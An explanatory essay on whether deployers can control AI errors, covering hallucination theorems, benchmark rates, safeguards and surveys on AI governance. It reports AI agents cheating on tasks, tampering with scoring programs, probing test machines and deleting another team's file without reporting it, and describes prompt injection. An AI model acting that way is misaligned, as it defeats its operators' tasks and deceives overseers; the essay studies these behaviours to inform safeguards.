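# Fatalism about controlling AI errors and its effect on safeguards

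## What is fatalism about AI errors, and who can hold it?

Fatalism about AI errors is the belief that nothing one does will appreciably change how often an AI system makes errors or how much harm those errors cause. Both people who build AI systems and people who only use them can hold this belief. It matters for safety because safeguards take money and effort, and someone who expects them to achieve nothing has little reason to adopt them. It is not obvious that the belief has this effect, however, since people may also take extra care around things they feel unable to control.

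An online furniture shop might answer customers through a chatbot built on a language model, a program that composes text from patterns in a very large body of writing. The shop rents the model from a supplier. Most of the chatbot's answers are right, but it occasionally tells a customer about a policy that does not exist, such as a 60-day return window on mattresses when the shop allows 30 days. The manager responds that all models do this.

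The imaginary shop's problem also occurs in practice. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, described a case at Anysphere, which makes the AI coding assistant Cursor. Users whose sessions kept ending when they switched devices wrote to customer support, and a bot called "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy, which did not exist. Users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, and a cofounder apologised on Reddit.

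In an earlier small-claims ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded a customer C$812.02, including interest and fees. The airline's chatbot had said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but the airline's policy page didn't allow claims after travel. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the ruling leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The case is therefore good evidence of how a company may argue about its chatbot's mistakes, but not of how language models behave.

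### The terms

The firm that trained the shop's model is a developer, and so is any firm that builds software on top of the model, such as the one that turned it into a shop assistant. The shop is a deployer because it uses an AI system in its own work or in a service to others. A company can be both, as Anysphere was when it sold a coding assistant as a developer and used a support bot as a deployer.

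A model error is an output or action of an AI system that is false, harmful or unintended. The 60-day return window is one, and so is an unauthorised refund if the chatbot can pay out refunds. The return window is also a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Usage varies a little. *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article from the payments trade outlet PYMNTS, uses "hallucination" only for things like made-up citations and wrong numbers, and calls an invented policy a "confabulation". Goldman's article uses "hallucination" for the invented login policy as well, and that wider sense is the common one.

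A safeguard is any measure that makes model errors rarer, catches them or limits their damage. Residual error is the error that remains once safeguards are in place.

The other terms describe the manager's beliefs. Her perceived control is how far she believes she can affect the number of invented policies, whether or not she can. Two narrower beliefs contribute to it. Response efficacy is the belief that a protective measure works, for instance that confining the chatbot to the text of the returns policy would stop most of the invented policies. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the measure, in her case with a small budget and one part-time web developer. She can have either belief without the other. If she lacks at least one of these beliefs about every measure she can think of, she is a fatalist about the chatbot.

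### What the manager might mean

The manager says "All models do this" without explaining what she thinks follows from it, and she could hold any of at least four beliefs about that.

1. Nobody can make the errors rarer. Invention is part of how language models work, and no setting, check or newer version will change that.
2. Somebody could, but we can't. A bank with forty engineers might get the errors down. A furniture shop will not.
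3. Controlling them is someone else's business. The supplier should fix its model, or the customer should read the returns page before buying a mattress.
4. The technology will spread whatever we do. Every competitor will have a chatbot by next year, flaws included, so there is no point in fussing over ours.

Only the belief that nobody can reduce the errors is fatalism without qualification, because it denies that any response would work (response efficacy). The belief that the shop lacks the means is fatalism about the shop's own efforts. It may be correct, and it leaves open that a cheaper tool or a more helpful supplier would make it possible to reduce the errors.

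Leaving AI errors to the supplier or the customer is harder to classify. It is fatalistic if a business believes that only others can control the errors, but not if it believes that it could act and should not have to. Air Canada's defence shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which belief a business holds. The airline told the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that the customer could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. That resembles the belief that control lies with others, but litigants choose arguments that might win, whether or not they believe them. Months before the ruling, an airline employee had written to the customer that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, so someone there evidently thought a fix was possible.

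The belief that AI will spread regardless is different from fatalism about its errors. A manager can be sure that every shop will have a chatbot and that she can make hers accurate. Her belief becomes fatalism about errors only if she also thinks something further, such as that customers will soon expect nonsense from every shop and one careful shop will make no difference.

These distinctions matter because different things would change the manager's mind depending on what she believes. If she thinks nobody can reduce errors, a demonstration that a check catches invented policies could persuade her otherwise. The same demonstration is useless if she already accepts that errors can be reduced but has no one to install the check. If she thinks the chatbot's statements are someone else's responsibility, a ruling like the one against Air Canada could change her mind, but it wouldn't show her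 how to make those statements true.

A person's position also limits which beliefs they can plausibly hold. An engineer at the firm that trained the model cannot hold a supplier responsible for its errors, though she can blame deployers who use it carelessly. The shop can blame both its supplier and its users. A company holds beliefs only through the people in it, who may disagree. The web developer may know of a check that would work while the manager has never heard of it. A survey answer from one of them is therefore stronger evidence about that person's beliefs than about the company's.

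### Three groups of safeguards

Some safeguards prevent errors. The shop can have the chatbot answer questions about returns only from the current policy text and decline to answer when the text doesn't cover the question. It can also test the chatbot on several hundred questions with known answers before each release and delay the release if too many replies are wrong.

Other safeguards catch errors after they occur. A second program can compare each draft reply with the policy text and block any that conflict with it before the customer sees them. Staff can read a sample of conversations every day, which catches mistakes later than the program does but also catches kinds that nobody thought to program a check for.

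The third group limits the damage. The shop can cap the refund the chatbot may grant without a person's approval, or give customers a quick way to reach a person. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January California will require businesses to try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back.

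Even if the manager is right that nobody can make the model invent fewer policies, a cap on refunds still limits the damage, and the worse she thinks the model is, the more reason she has to want one. To conclude that nothing she does will matter, she has to doubt measures that limit damage as well as those that prevent and catch errors. People who say that hallucination is inevitable are usually making a claim only about prevention.

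### Realism, indifference and overconfidence

Three other attitudes can produce the same remark from the manager, and two of them can also produce the same unprotected chatbot.

The realist holds only that no one can eliminate the errors. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, expressed this view after the Cursor affair. In a post that Goldman quotes, she wrote that "AI makes mistakes", that AI cannot take responsibility for them, and that the responsibility therefore "falls on you". She starts from the same premise as the furniture manager but asks company leaders to do more.

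The indifferent manager thinks she could reduce the errors but that doing so isn't worth the trouble. This isn't necessarily foolish, because a large airline can pay many awards of C$812.02 before they add up to the price of a better system, at least if bad publicity costs it nothing.

The overconfident manager thinks AI errors are already under control. The Air Canada chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy, but anyone who counted on that link as a safeguard would have been mistaken, because the customer believed the chatbot and the tribunal found that reasonable.

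A missing safeguard therefore reveals little about why it is missing. To find out, one has to ask the manager whether the shop could halve the number of policies its chatbot invents by spending twice as much on it, and whether that would be worth having. A fatalist would say no to the first question and may well say yes to the second. An indifferent manager would say yes to the first and no to the second, while an overconfident one would say there are hardly any invented policies left to halve. These three can't be distinguished by a survey that covers only whether a company worries about AI errors, or only whether it has safeguards.

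Going from realism to fatalism is an easy logical mistake. "No one can eliminate the errors" means that the chatbot will still invent a policy in some conversations, whatever the safeguard. "No one can reduce them" means that no safeguard makes this happen less often. The first statement can be true while the second is badly wrong. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 conversations a month contain an invented policy. If confining the chatbot to the policy text brings that down to 80, and an automatic check catches half of those, 40 remain, a fifth of the original number.

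Fatalism is tempting partly because people look at whether errors happen and not at how many, which hides progress when volume is high. If errors are independent and each conversation has probability *p* of containing one, the chance of at least one in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 10,000 conversations a month, this is practically 100% both before the safeguards (*p* = 0.02) and after them (*p* = 0.004). A manager who asks each month whether the chatbot has made something up again will hear yes every time, and may conclude that the safeguards did nothing. At 100 conversations a month, the same improvement would lower the chance from about 87% to about 33%, and she would notice.

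The legal standard in the Air Canada case also fits reducing errors better than eliminating them. The Civil Resolution Tribunal held that a company must take reasonable care to keep its statements accurate, without requiring that its chatbot never err, and it found against the airline for failing to take that care.

### Where the idea of perceived control comes from

In 1966, the psychologist Julian Rotter drew the best-known distinction between beliefs about control, which is between an internal and an external "locus of control". LearnLab's *Locus of Control*, a reference article on learning research, quotes his definition. People with an external locus attribute what happens to them to luck or fate, to powerful others, or to surrounding forces too complex to predict, while people with an internal locus attribute it to their own actions. The external explanations are easy to apply to AI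 errors. Someone might say that an error was bad luck, that the supplier decides everything, or that nobody understands what goes on inside the network. But Rotter meant a general outlook that a person carries from one situation to the next. The furniture manager may feel in control of everything except the chatbot, so a questionnaire on locus of control would probably be a poor way to find AI fatalists.

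Martin Seligman and Steven Maier asked how such a belief might arise. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the original 1967 experiment. Dogs in one group could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks at the same times as a partner in the first, but could do nothing to stop them. A third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs were put in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks and those that had received none learned to escape well, but the dogs that had lacked control failed to learn. In a further experiment, dogs that first received shocks they could stop did not become passive after later shocks they could not stop. The researchers called this effect immunization.

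Seligman and Maier compared the probability of an outcome if an animal acts with its probability if the animal does not. The animal has control if any possible act changes that probability. They theorized that the dogs had learned that nothing they did changed it and expected this to remain true, and they called the result learned helplessness. By the same definition, "no one can reduce the errors" denies that people have control, while "no one can eliminate them" does not, because control requires only that acting changes the probability.

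Experiments with people followed. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) describe one that Hiroto had published the year before, which used loud noise instead of shocks. People who had sat through noise they could not stop tended to put up with later noise that they could have stopped. People also tended to be passive if their personality leaned towards Rotter's external control, or if the instructions presented the outcome as a matter of chance. The effect of the instructions is the most suggestive for AI, because a manager may have heard many times that all models hallucinate without ever having tried a safeguard and watched it fail. Still, a volunteer enduring noise in a laboratory is in a very different situation from a company choosing software.

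The theory's own inventors have since nearly reversed it. The dogs' passivity wore off within two or three days, which is odd if they had learned a lasting lesson. Working mostly with male rats, Maier's laboratory found that prolonged shock by itself strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, and that this activity causes the passivity. When a rat can stop the shock, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect this and damp the response. According to Baratta and colleagues, passivity follows from the bad experience itself, and what an animal learns is that it has control. A rat under shock is a poor model of a manager, but if any of this carries over, a manager's fatalism may come less from a string of failed safeguards than from never having seen one work.

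In 1978, risk researchers Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, to find out why some risks frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. In that study and Slovic's later ones, two dimensions accounted for much of the variation in the ratings, and the researchers called one of them dread. Slovic's later work included lack of control in dread, along with catastrophic and fatal consequences.

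Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans and found that uncontrollability contributed more to dread than it had originally. On seven-point scales, nuclear power scored 2.2 for controllability and 5.3 for dread, while bicycles scored 5.4 and 1.6. Across the 30 activities, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.70. This does not show that lack of control causes dread, because the activities people rated as uncontrollable also tended to be the involuntary and catastrophic ones. In 1978, people wanted the activities they saw as riskiest made safer than the rest, but in the repeat that relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

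To measure control, raters in these studies judged how far someone exposed to a risk can avoid death or serious injury by skill or diligence. Surgery scored 2.7, about as low as commercial aviation. Surgeons have a great deal of influence over how an operation goes, but the raters were thinking as patients. With the furniture shop's chatbot, the customer is like the patient, and the manager is more like the surgeon.

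## How much control do deployers actually have over model errors?

Deployers cannot eliminate model errors, but they can change how many occur, often several-fold, and limit the harm each one does. They do this mainly by choosing which model to use, what material to give it, which questions to let it answer and what checks to put around it. They have less control over errors that attackers provoke, and almost none over how the supplier trains the model.

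The best-known argument to the contrary rests on theorems proving that hallucination is inevitable, an idea that has spread widely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) finds it in an online encyclopedia and in a *Nature* article whose headline begins "AI hallucinations can't be stopped" and continues "but these techniques can limit their damage". The theorems are sound, but they don't show that nobody can make the errors rarer, so they don't support the furniture manager's "All models do this" if that is what it meant.

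### A truth built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, avoided defining truth in the real world by using a simpler, formal world. In it, a question is any finite string of characters, and each question has exactly one correct answer. A language model is any program that always finishes and returns an answer. It learns from any number of example questions paired with their correct answers. It hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

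The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

1. Number all the models, counting each stage of each model's training as a separate entry. This is possible for any collection of models that a program could list, and all current models belong to such a collection.
2. Number all the possible questions.
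3. Define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on down the list.
4. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

A small change makes the result stronger. Suppose the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of every model whose number is no higher than the question's. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later question, and likewise each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. This also holds for a list containing just one model, so for any model there is a set of correct answers that makes it wrong about infinitely many questions. A model therefore cannot eliminate its own hallucinations by checking its own work.

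This proof defines the correct answers after the models, choosing them to contradict the models' outputs. Nothing in the argument suggests that the correct answer to a question about mattress returns is defined that way. Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, using problems that take too long to compute. One is listing every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet, where each extra letter doubles the work. They acknowledge that their result does not explain hallucinations on problems that a model can feasibly compute. An invented returns policy is a hallucination of this kind, since reading out "30 days" takes very little computation.

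The theorem also covers only models that learn the truth from training examples. Xu and colleagues say it does not apply once a model receives outside information about the correct answer, for instance from a database. The shop provides such information when it gives the chatbot its policy text. A model also does not hallucinate when it declines to answer. Overall, Xu and colleagues argue for safeguards, and they advise against leaving safety-critical decisions to a language model without guardrails, a knowledge base or human control.

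### Facts that appear only once

The other proof is about how often models hallucinate, which is closer to what a deployer cares about. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts from calibration, a standard statisticians apply to forecasters. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. In the paper's sense, a language model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear about that often in naturally occurring text.

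Some facts follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. If the training text doesn't mention that lunch, no model can infer it, however intelligent. But new text constantly reports lunches that nobody has mentioned before, so a calibrated model has to give some probability to lunches it has never seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing can roughly estimate this probability, the chance that the next observation will be new, from the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. Nothing in the training text shows which of the unseen lunches really happened, and false lunches vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on false ones.

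Kalai and Vempala turned this into a lower bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact, and *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and the facts are easy to get wrong. If half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model that writes about lunches will make up about half of the lunches it describes.

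The bound assumes that the training text is error-free and, roughly, that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. *Innovation* (2026), a later analysis, points out that a version of the bound with fewer assumptions no longer rules anything out once the training text is large enough relative to the pool of unseen statements.

Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Their formula subtracts miscalibration, so a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated. Developers already make that trade in post-training, when they adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. The argument also does not cover facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published books, or facts that follow rules, such as sums.

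It also leaves out the furniture shop's problem. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate when it works from a document it has been given, because anyone who can check its replies against the document can filter out the bad ones.

### Declining to answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the bound to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They reasoned that producing a valid answer is at least as hard as judging whether a given answer is valid. A model's error rate must therefore be at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge answers, minus corrections that are usually small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

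"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Its counterexample is a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else and so never hallucinates. Few people would pay for such a program, but it disproves the claim that no system can avoid hallucination. It also illustrates the trade-off involved, since a system can nearly always make fewer false statements by answering fewer questions.

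Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still guess because of how they are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than not answering. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones, which also encourages models to guess.

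The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9, the deduction for a mistake is nine points.

The furniture shop has no say over the industry's benchmarks, but it can choose how to score its own tests. If the manager tries two models on several hundred customer questions and deducts nine points for every invented policy, she may well choose a different model than if she only counted right answers. The penalty should depend on how much a false answer harms the shop compared with an unhelpful one.

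Suzuki and colleagues answered the diagonal argument more directly. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, a model that is wrong about every question longer than a million characters and right about all the others is wrong infinitely often, but no customer would ever notice. Suzuki and colleagues proved that, whatever the correct answers are, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long the questions tend to be. This result is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues.

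The proof offers only limited reassurance, however, because it does not show that any existing training set is good enough, and it sets aside the case that worried Kalai and Vempala, in which the training data leave out part of the real world. Also, only the developer can provide better training data. The more useful lesson for a deployer is that errors should be common when a model must answer obscure questions from memory, and can be much rarer when the answer is in the text it is given or it is free to decline.

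### How much the choice of model matters

Measured error rates differ enormously between models, but the headline figures are easy to misread because each test divides by something different.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Vectara, a software company, runs a leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported information when they summarise a document. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reported results from both. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures cheating by AI agents (models that carry out tasks).

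| Test | What counts as an error | Divided by | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | A wrong answer | All questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined | 22% to 94% (26 models) |
| Vectara's leaderboard | A summary with information that is not in the document | All summaries | 1.8% to 5.4% (top 15 models) |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | A run in which the agent cheated | All runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% (20 models) |

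A hallucination rate of 94% on AA-Omniscience means that when the model lacks the right answer, it nearly always gives a wrong one instead of declining. It does not mean that 94% of the model's answers are false. Suppose model A answers 57 of 100 questions correctly, gets 37 wrong and declines 6. Its hallucination rate is 37 out of 43, or 86%. Model B answers 20 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 60, for a rate of 20 out of 80, or 25%. Model B has the lower hallucination rate, but half of the answers it gives are false, compared with 39% of model A's. A deployer should ask for the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers separately, because the hallucination rate alone doesn't show how much a model knows.

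The measure is still useful because it captures the tendency to guess that Kalai and colleagues described. That tendency doesn't simply follow a model's price or size. In the AI Index figures, Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, while its much larger Claude Opus 4.6 had 61%. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, listed a new lowest rate of 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. The firm has since revised the test, so newer scores may not be comparable with these.

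The summarising rates are lower partly because the task is easier, since the model is given the source text, and partly because the AI Index shows only the top 15 models for that task. The gap between 1.8% and 22% therefore does not show that giving a model a document removes nine-tenths of its errors. The rise since the previous year, when the top models scored between 1.3% and 2.9%, is not evidence that summaries got worse either, because the models were different.

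In Gray Swan's test, an agent cheats if it reaches its goal by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

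Choosing a trusted supplier isn't enough, because cheating rates can vary widely between one supplier's models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, down from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, and Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, a large improvement on Gemini 3.8 Flash. A supplier that does well on one kind of error may also do badly on another. xAI had the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience in April, but its later Grok 4.7 came second to last for cheating, at 50.9%.

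Small differences between the best models mean little. Gray Swan ran each variant of its scenarios only five times, and the uncertainty range for its Claude Opus 5.5 estimate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The company funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private testing to AI developers. But these limitations could not plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, and a deployer can close much of that gap by changing supplier or model version.

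Deployers cannot reduce the rate of model errors to zero. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do.

### What a deployer can add

Telling the model not to misbehave is the easiest safeguard. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how well this works by giving 22 models 23 hacking exercises, each with a hidden piece of text to find as proof of success. Each model tried each exercise under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look up the solution, and the strictest listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Kouremetis's team then audited all 1,518 attempts individually.

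When models received no warning, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved cheating. Across the three conditions, adding a few sentences of instructions reduced the tendency to cheat by about three-quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still achieved some successes by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the warning increased cheating in four models. The method also changed, from searching the web for solutions to probing the computers that ran the test, so a deployer who watched only for web searches would have overestimated the benefit.

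The number of attempts works out to one per model, exercise and set of instructions, so the results for any single model are rough. The exercises also involved breaking into computers, which customers don't ask a furniture chatbot to do. Still, the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a deployer's actions make no difference, because only the instructions changed. It also shows why a deployer should test a safeguard on the model it uses before relying on it.

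Giving the model sources to work from is the more obvious remedy for invented facts. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search or retrieval, the automatic lookup of relevant documents, reduced hallucination, but they caution that it is not a complete fix. If the search finds nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess will still guess, so the shop's chatbot needs to be allowed to say that the policy doesn't cover a question.

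Retrieval also doesn't fix errors that aren't caused by missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. For such errors, the deployer needs another model or a setting that allows more reasoning, which usually makes replies slower and more expensive.

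Output checks have a different drawback, false alarms. In the earlier example, the shop's automatic check caught 40 of the 80 invented policies left among 10,000 monthly conversations. Suppose it also wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,920 good conversations. That makes 99 false alarms, about 70% of everything it blocks. If a member of staff spends three minutes on each blocked conversation, the shop pays for roughly seven hours of work a month to stop 40 errors. A stricter check would catch more errors but waste more time. As errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what the check blocks, and staff can more easily start approving everything without reading it.

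When agents work together, catching one agent's bad output may not stop others from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat that had passed the check, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

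Wiping the record afterwards would probably not solve the problem either. When Vaid gave agents a new task with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A deployer would do better to keep rejected work out of the shared record, and perhaps to start each task with fresh agents, although the experiments did not test that as a safeguard. None of this applies to a shop with a single chatbot that answers each customer separately.

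### What suppliers keep to themselves

A deployer that rents a model usually cannot retrain it and often knows little about how the supplier trained it. According to Stanford HAI, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing resources and what happens after models go into use.

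Secrecy about training data makes errors harder for deployers to predict. Kalai and Vempala's bound depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text, so someone who could search that text would know on which subjects to distrust the model. Without that access, the deployer has to find out by trial, subject by subject. If suppliers published the errors that occur once models are in use, a small shop could also learn from those that thousands of other customers had encountered.

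Suppliers are also selective about which test results they publish. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report scores on benchmarks of general ability, but that most entries for safety, fairness and factual accuracy were empty. Developers test for these internally but rarely publish the results in a form that lets a buyer compare two models, so independent measurements such as AA-Omniscience and Gray Swan's tracker are valuable to deployers despite their imperfections.

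These gaps make control more expensive, especially for small deployers. A bank can build its own tests, but the furniture manager has only a part-time web developer. Still, she doesn't need the supplier to find out how often the chatbot gets her own policies wrong, which is the information she needs most. She can get a first estimate in an afternoon with a spreadsheet of questions.

### Errors that someone wants to happen

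Attackers can also cause errors deliberately. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them as if they came from its owner. For example, a customer could send a shop's chatbot an attachment containing an instruction to approve a refund. Developers and government security agencies now generally treat prompt injection as a risk to reduce and contain, and do not promise complete prevention.

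The choice of model also affects resistance to injected instructions, but the ranking differs from the one for cheating. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models, which did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best on cheating, were among the most resistant. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was among the least resistant, and attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time.

A low error rate is less reassuring with attackers than with ordinary customers, because attackers can keep trying. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, attempts to make models break their rules succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 6 tries against the least resistant model and about 231 against the most resistant. Having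 to make about forty times as many attempts will put off many people, but a determined attacker can automate them.

Some well-informed people share the manager's doubt that anyone can prevent this kind of error. But if the deployer caps refunds at £20 and locks any account that makes a few suspicious requests, the attacker gains very little from 231 tries.

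## How much control do companies say they have?

Companies' answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Most technology leaders say they are accountable for AI systems they do not fully control. Yet nearly all security leaders are confident that their AI agents have no more access than they need. Only a third of security leaders have limited that access to what each task requires. The surveys had no question about whether model errors can be reduced at all, so the results do not show how common fatalism is.

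### Accountable without full control

The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) reports a survey IBM ran with the research firm Oxford Economics between January and April 2026. The 2,000 respondents were chief information officers, chief technology officers and similar executives in 19 industries. Their organisations have 33,500 employees on average, so they are closer to a large bank than to the furniture shop.

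Two-thirds said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control, and 77% said AI adoption was outpacing their governance (the rules, roles and technical controls that keep AI systems within bounds). Only 11% felt completely prepared for the scale at which they expected to deploy AI agents over the next year. These results depend heavily on words like "fully" and "completely", but IBM paraphrases its questions instead of printing them.

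A leader who controls nearly everything about a system still does not fully control it, so many of the two-thirds must simply be realistic. Similarly, the 89% who did not feel completely prepared could be resigned, almost ready, or anywhere in between.

Much of the missing control may also stem from how companies adopt AI rather than from how language models behave. Seventy percent of the leaders said teams deploy technology faster than the IT department can track, and more than two-thirds said business units bypass IT to adopt AI. A chief information officer can't control a chatbot she doesn't know about, though the marketing department that bought it might be able to. She may therefore think that AI errors can be controlled, but by her colleagues rather than by her.

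These leaders have some reason for unease. On average, their organisations had 54 incidents involving AI agents in the previous year, of which about nine (17%) were severe and took more than four hours to contain.

IBM also tried to measure how much control each organisation had built. It looked at seven features of how organisations govern their agents: ownership, access controls, monitoring of activity, ways to override an agent, risk assessment before deployment, procedures for rolling back changes, and a formal governance framework. Nobody can observe "governance maturity" directly, so IBM estimated it with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that infers a hidden quantity from several visible ones. In its usual form, the method treats an organisation's answer about each feature as

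*x* = *λ* × *G* + *e*

Here *x* is the answer, *G* is the organisation's hidden maturity, *λ* is how closely that feature correlates with maturity, and *e* is everything else that affects the answer, including misunderstandings. Features that tend to occur together get a high *λ* and count for more in the final score. IBM used the scores to place organisations on a scale from "reactive" control to "engineered and adaptive" control.

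Organisations with what IBM calls orchestrated control had deployed 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance, and their operating margins were 18% higher. As the number of agents grew, incident rates stayed fairly flat in organisations with strong governance, but incidents rose in proportion in those with weak governance.

IBM put these findings under the heading "Governance maturity determines how safely AI scales", but warns in its methodology section that such associations "should not be interpreted as proof of direct causality". The warning is right. A company with thousands of agents can't check them all by hand, so it may have adopted automated controls after deploying the agents. Profitable companies can also more easily afford good engineers. And a single executive answered for each organisation, and one who is proud of the company may describe its safeguards,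 incidents and finances generously.

Another bias has the opposite effect, because the incident count includes only incidents that an organisation detected. This makes a company with no monitoring look safer than it is and good governance look less useful than it is.

Comparing the leaders' sense of control with their governance scores would be useful for studying fatalism. IBM collected both from the same 2,000 people, but its report does not compare them.

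### Stopping a system that has gone wrong

The ability to switch an AI system off is a safeguard that limits damage. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors, security staff and related professions, surveyed more than 3,400 people worldwide about how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Of these, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

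ISACA (2026) ran the European part of the poll from 6 to 22 February among 681 people. Of these, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt a system, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. The 21% cannot be compared with the 32% because the time limits differ, but the share who did not know looks much the same in Europe as in the rest of the world.

The European figures don't support ISACA's inference that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. Some respondents didn't know how long a shutdown takes, but that doesn't mean it takes long. Many respondents work in audit or privacy, and an engineer in the same organisation may know the answer. Of the respondents worldwide who gave a time, about 82% said an hour or less.

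Not knowing is still a bad sign, because somebody has to know during an incident. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), which covers the same poll, reported that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Only 12% had such a process and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI security gap*. At least 20% of respondents therefore believed they could stop a system within an hour without a documented, regularly tested way to do it. Mascellino's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (2026) reported that 71% of organisations had not run an exercise for AI incidents.

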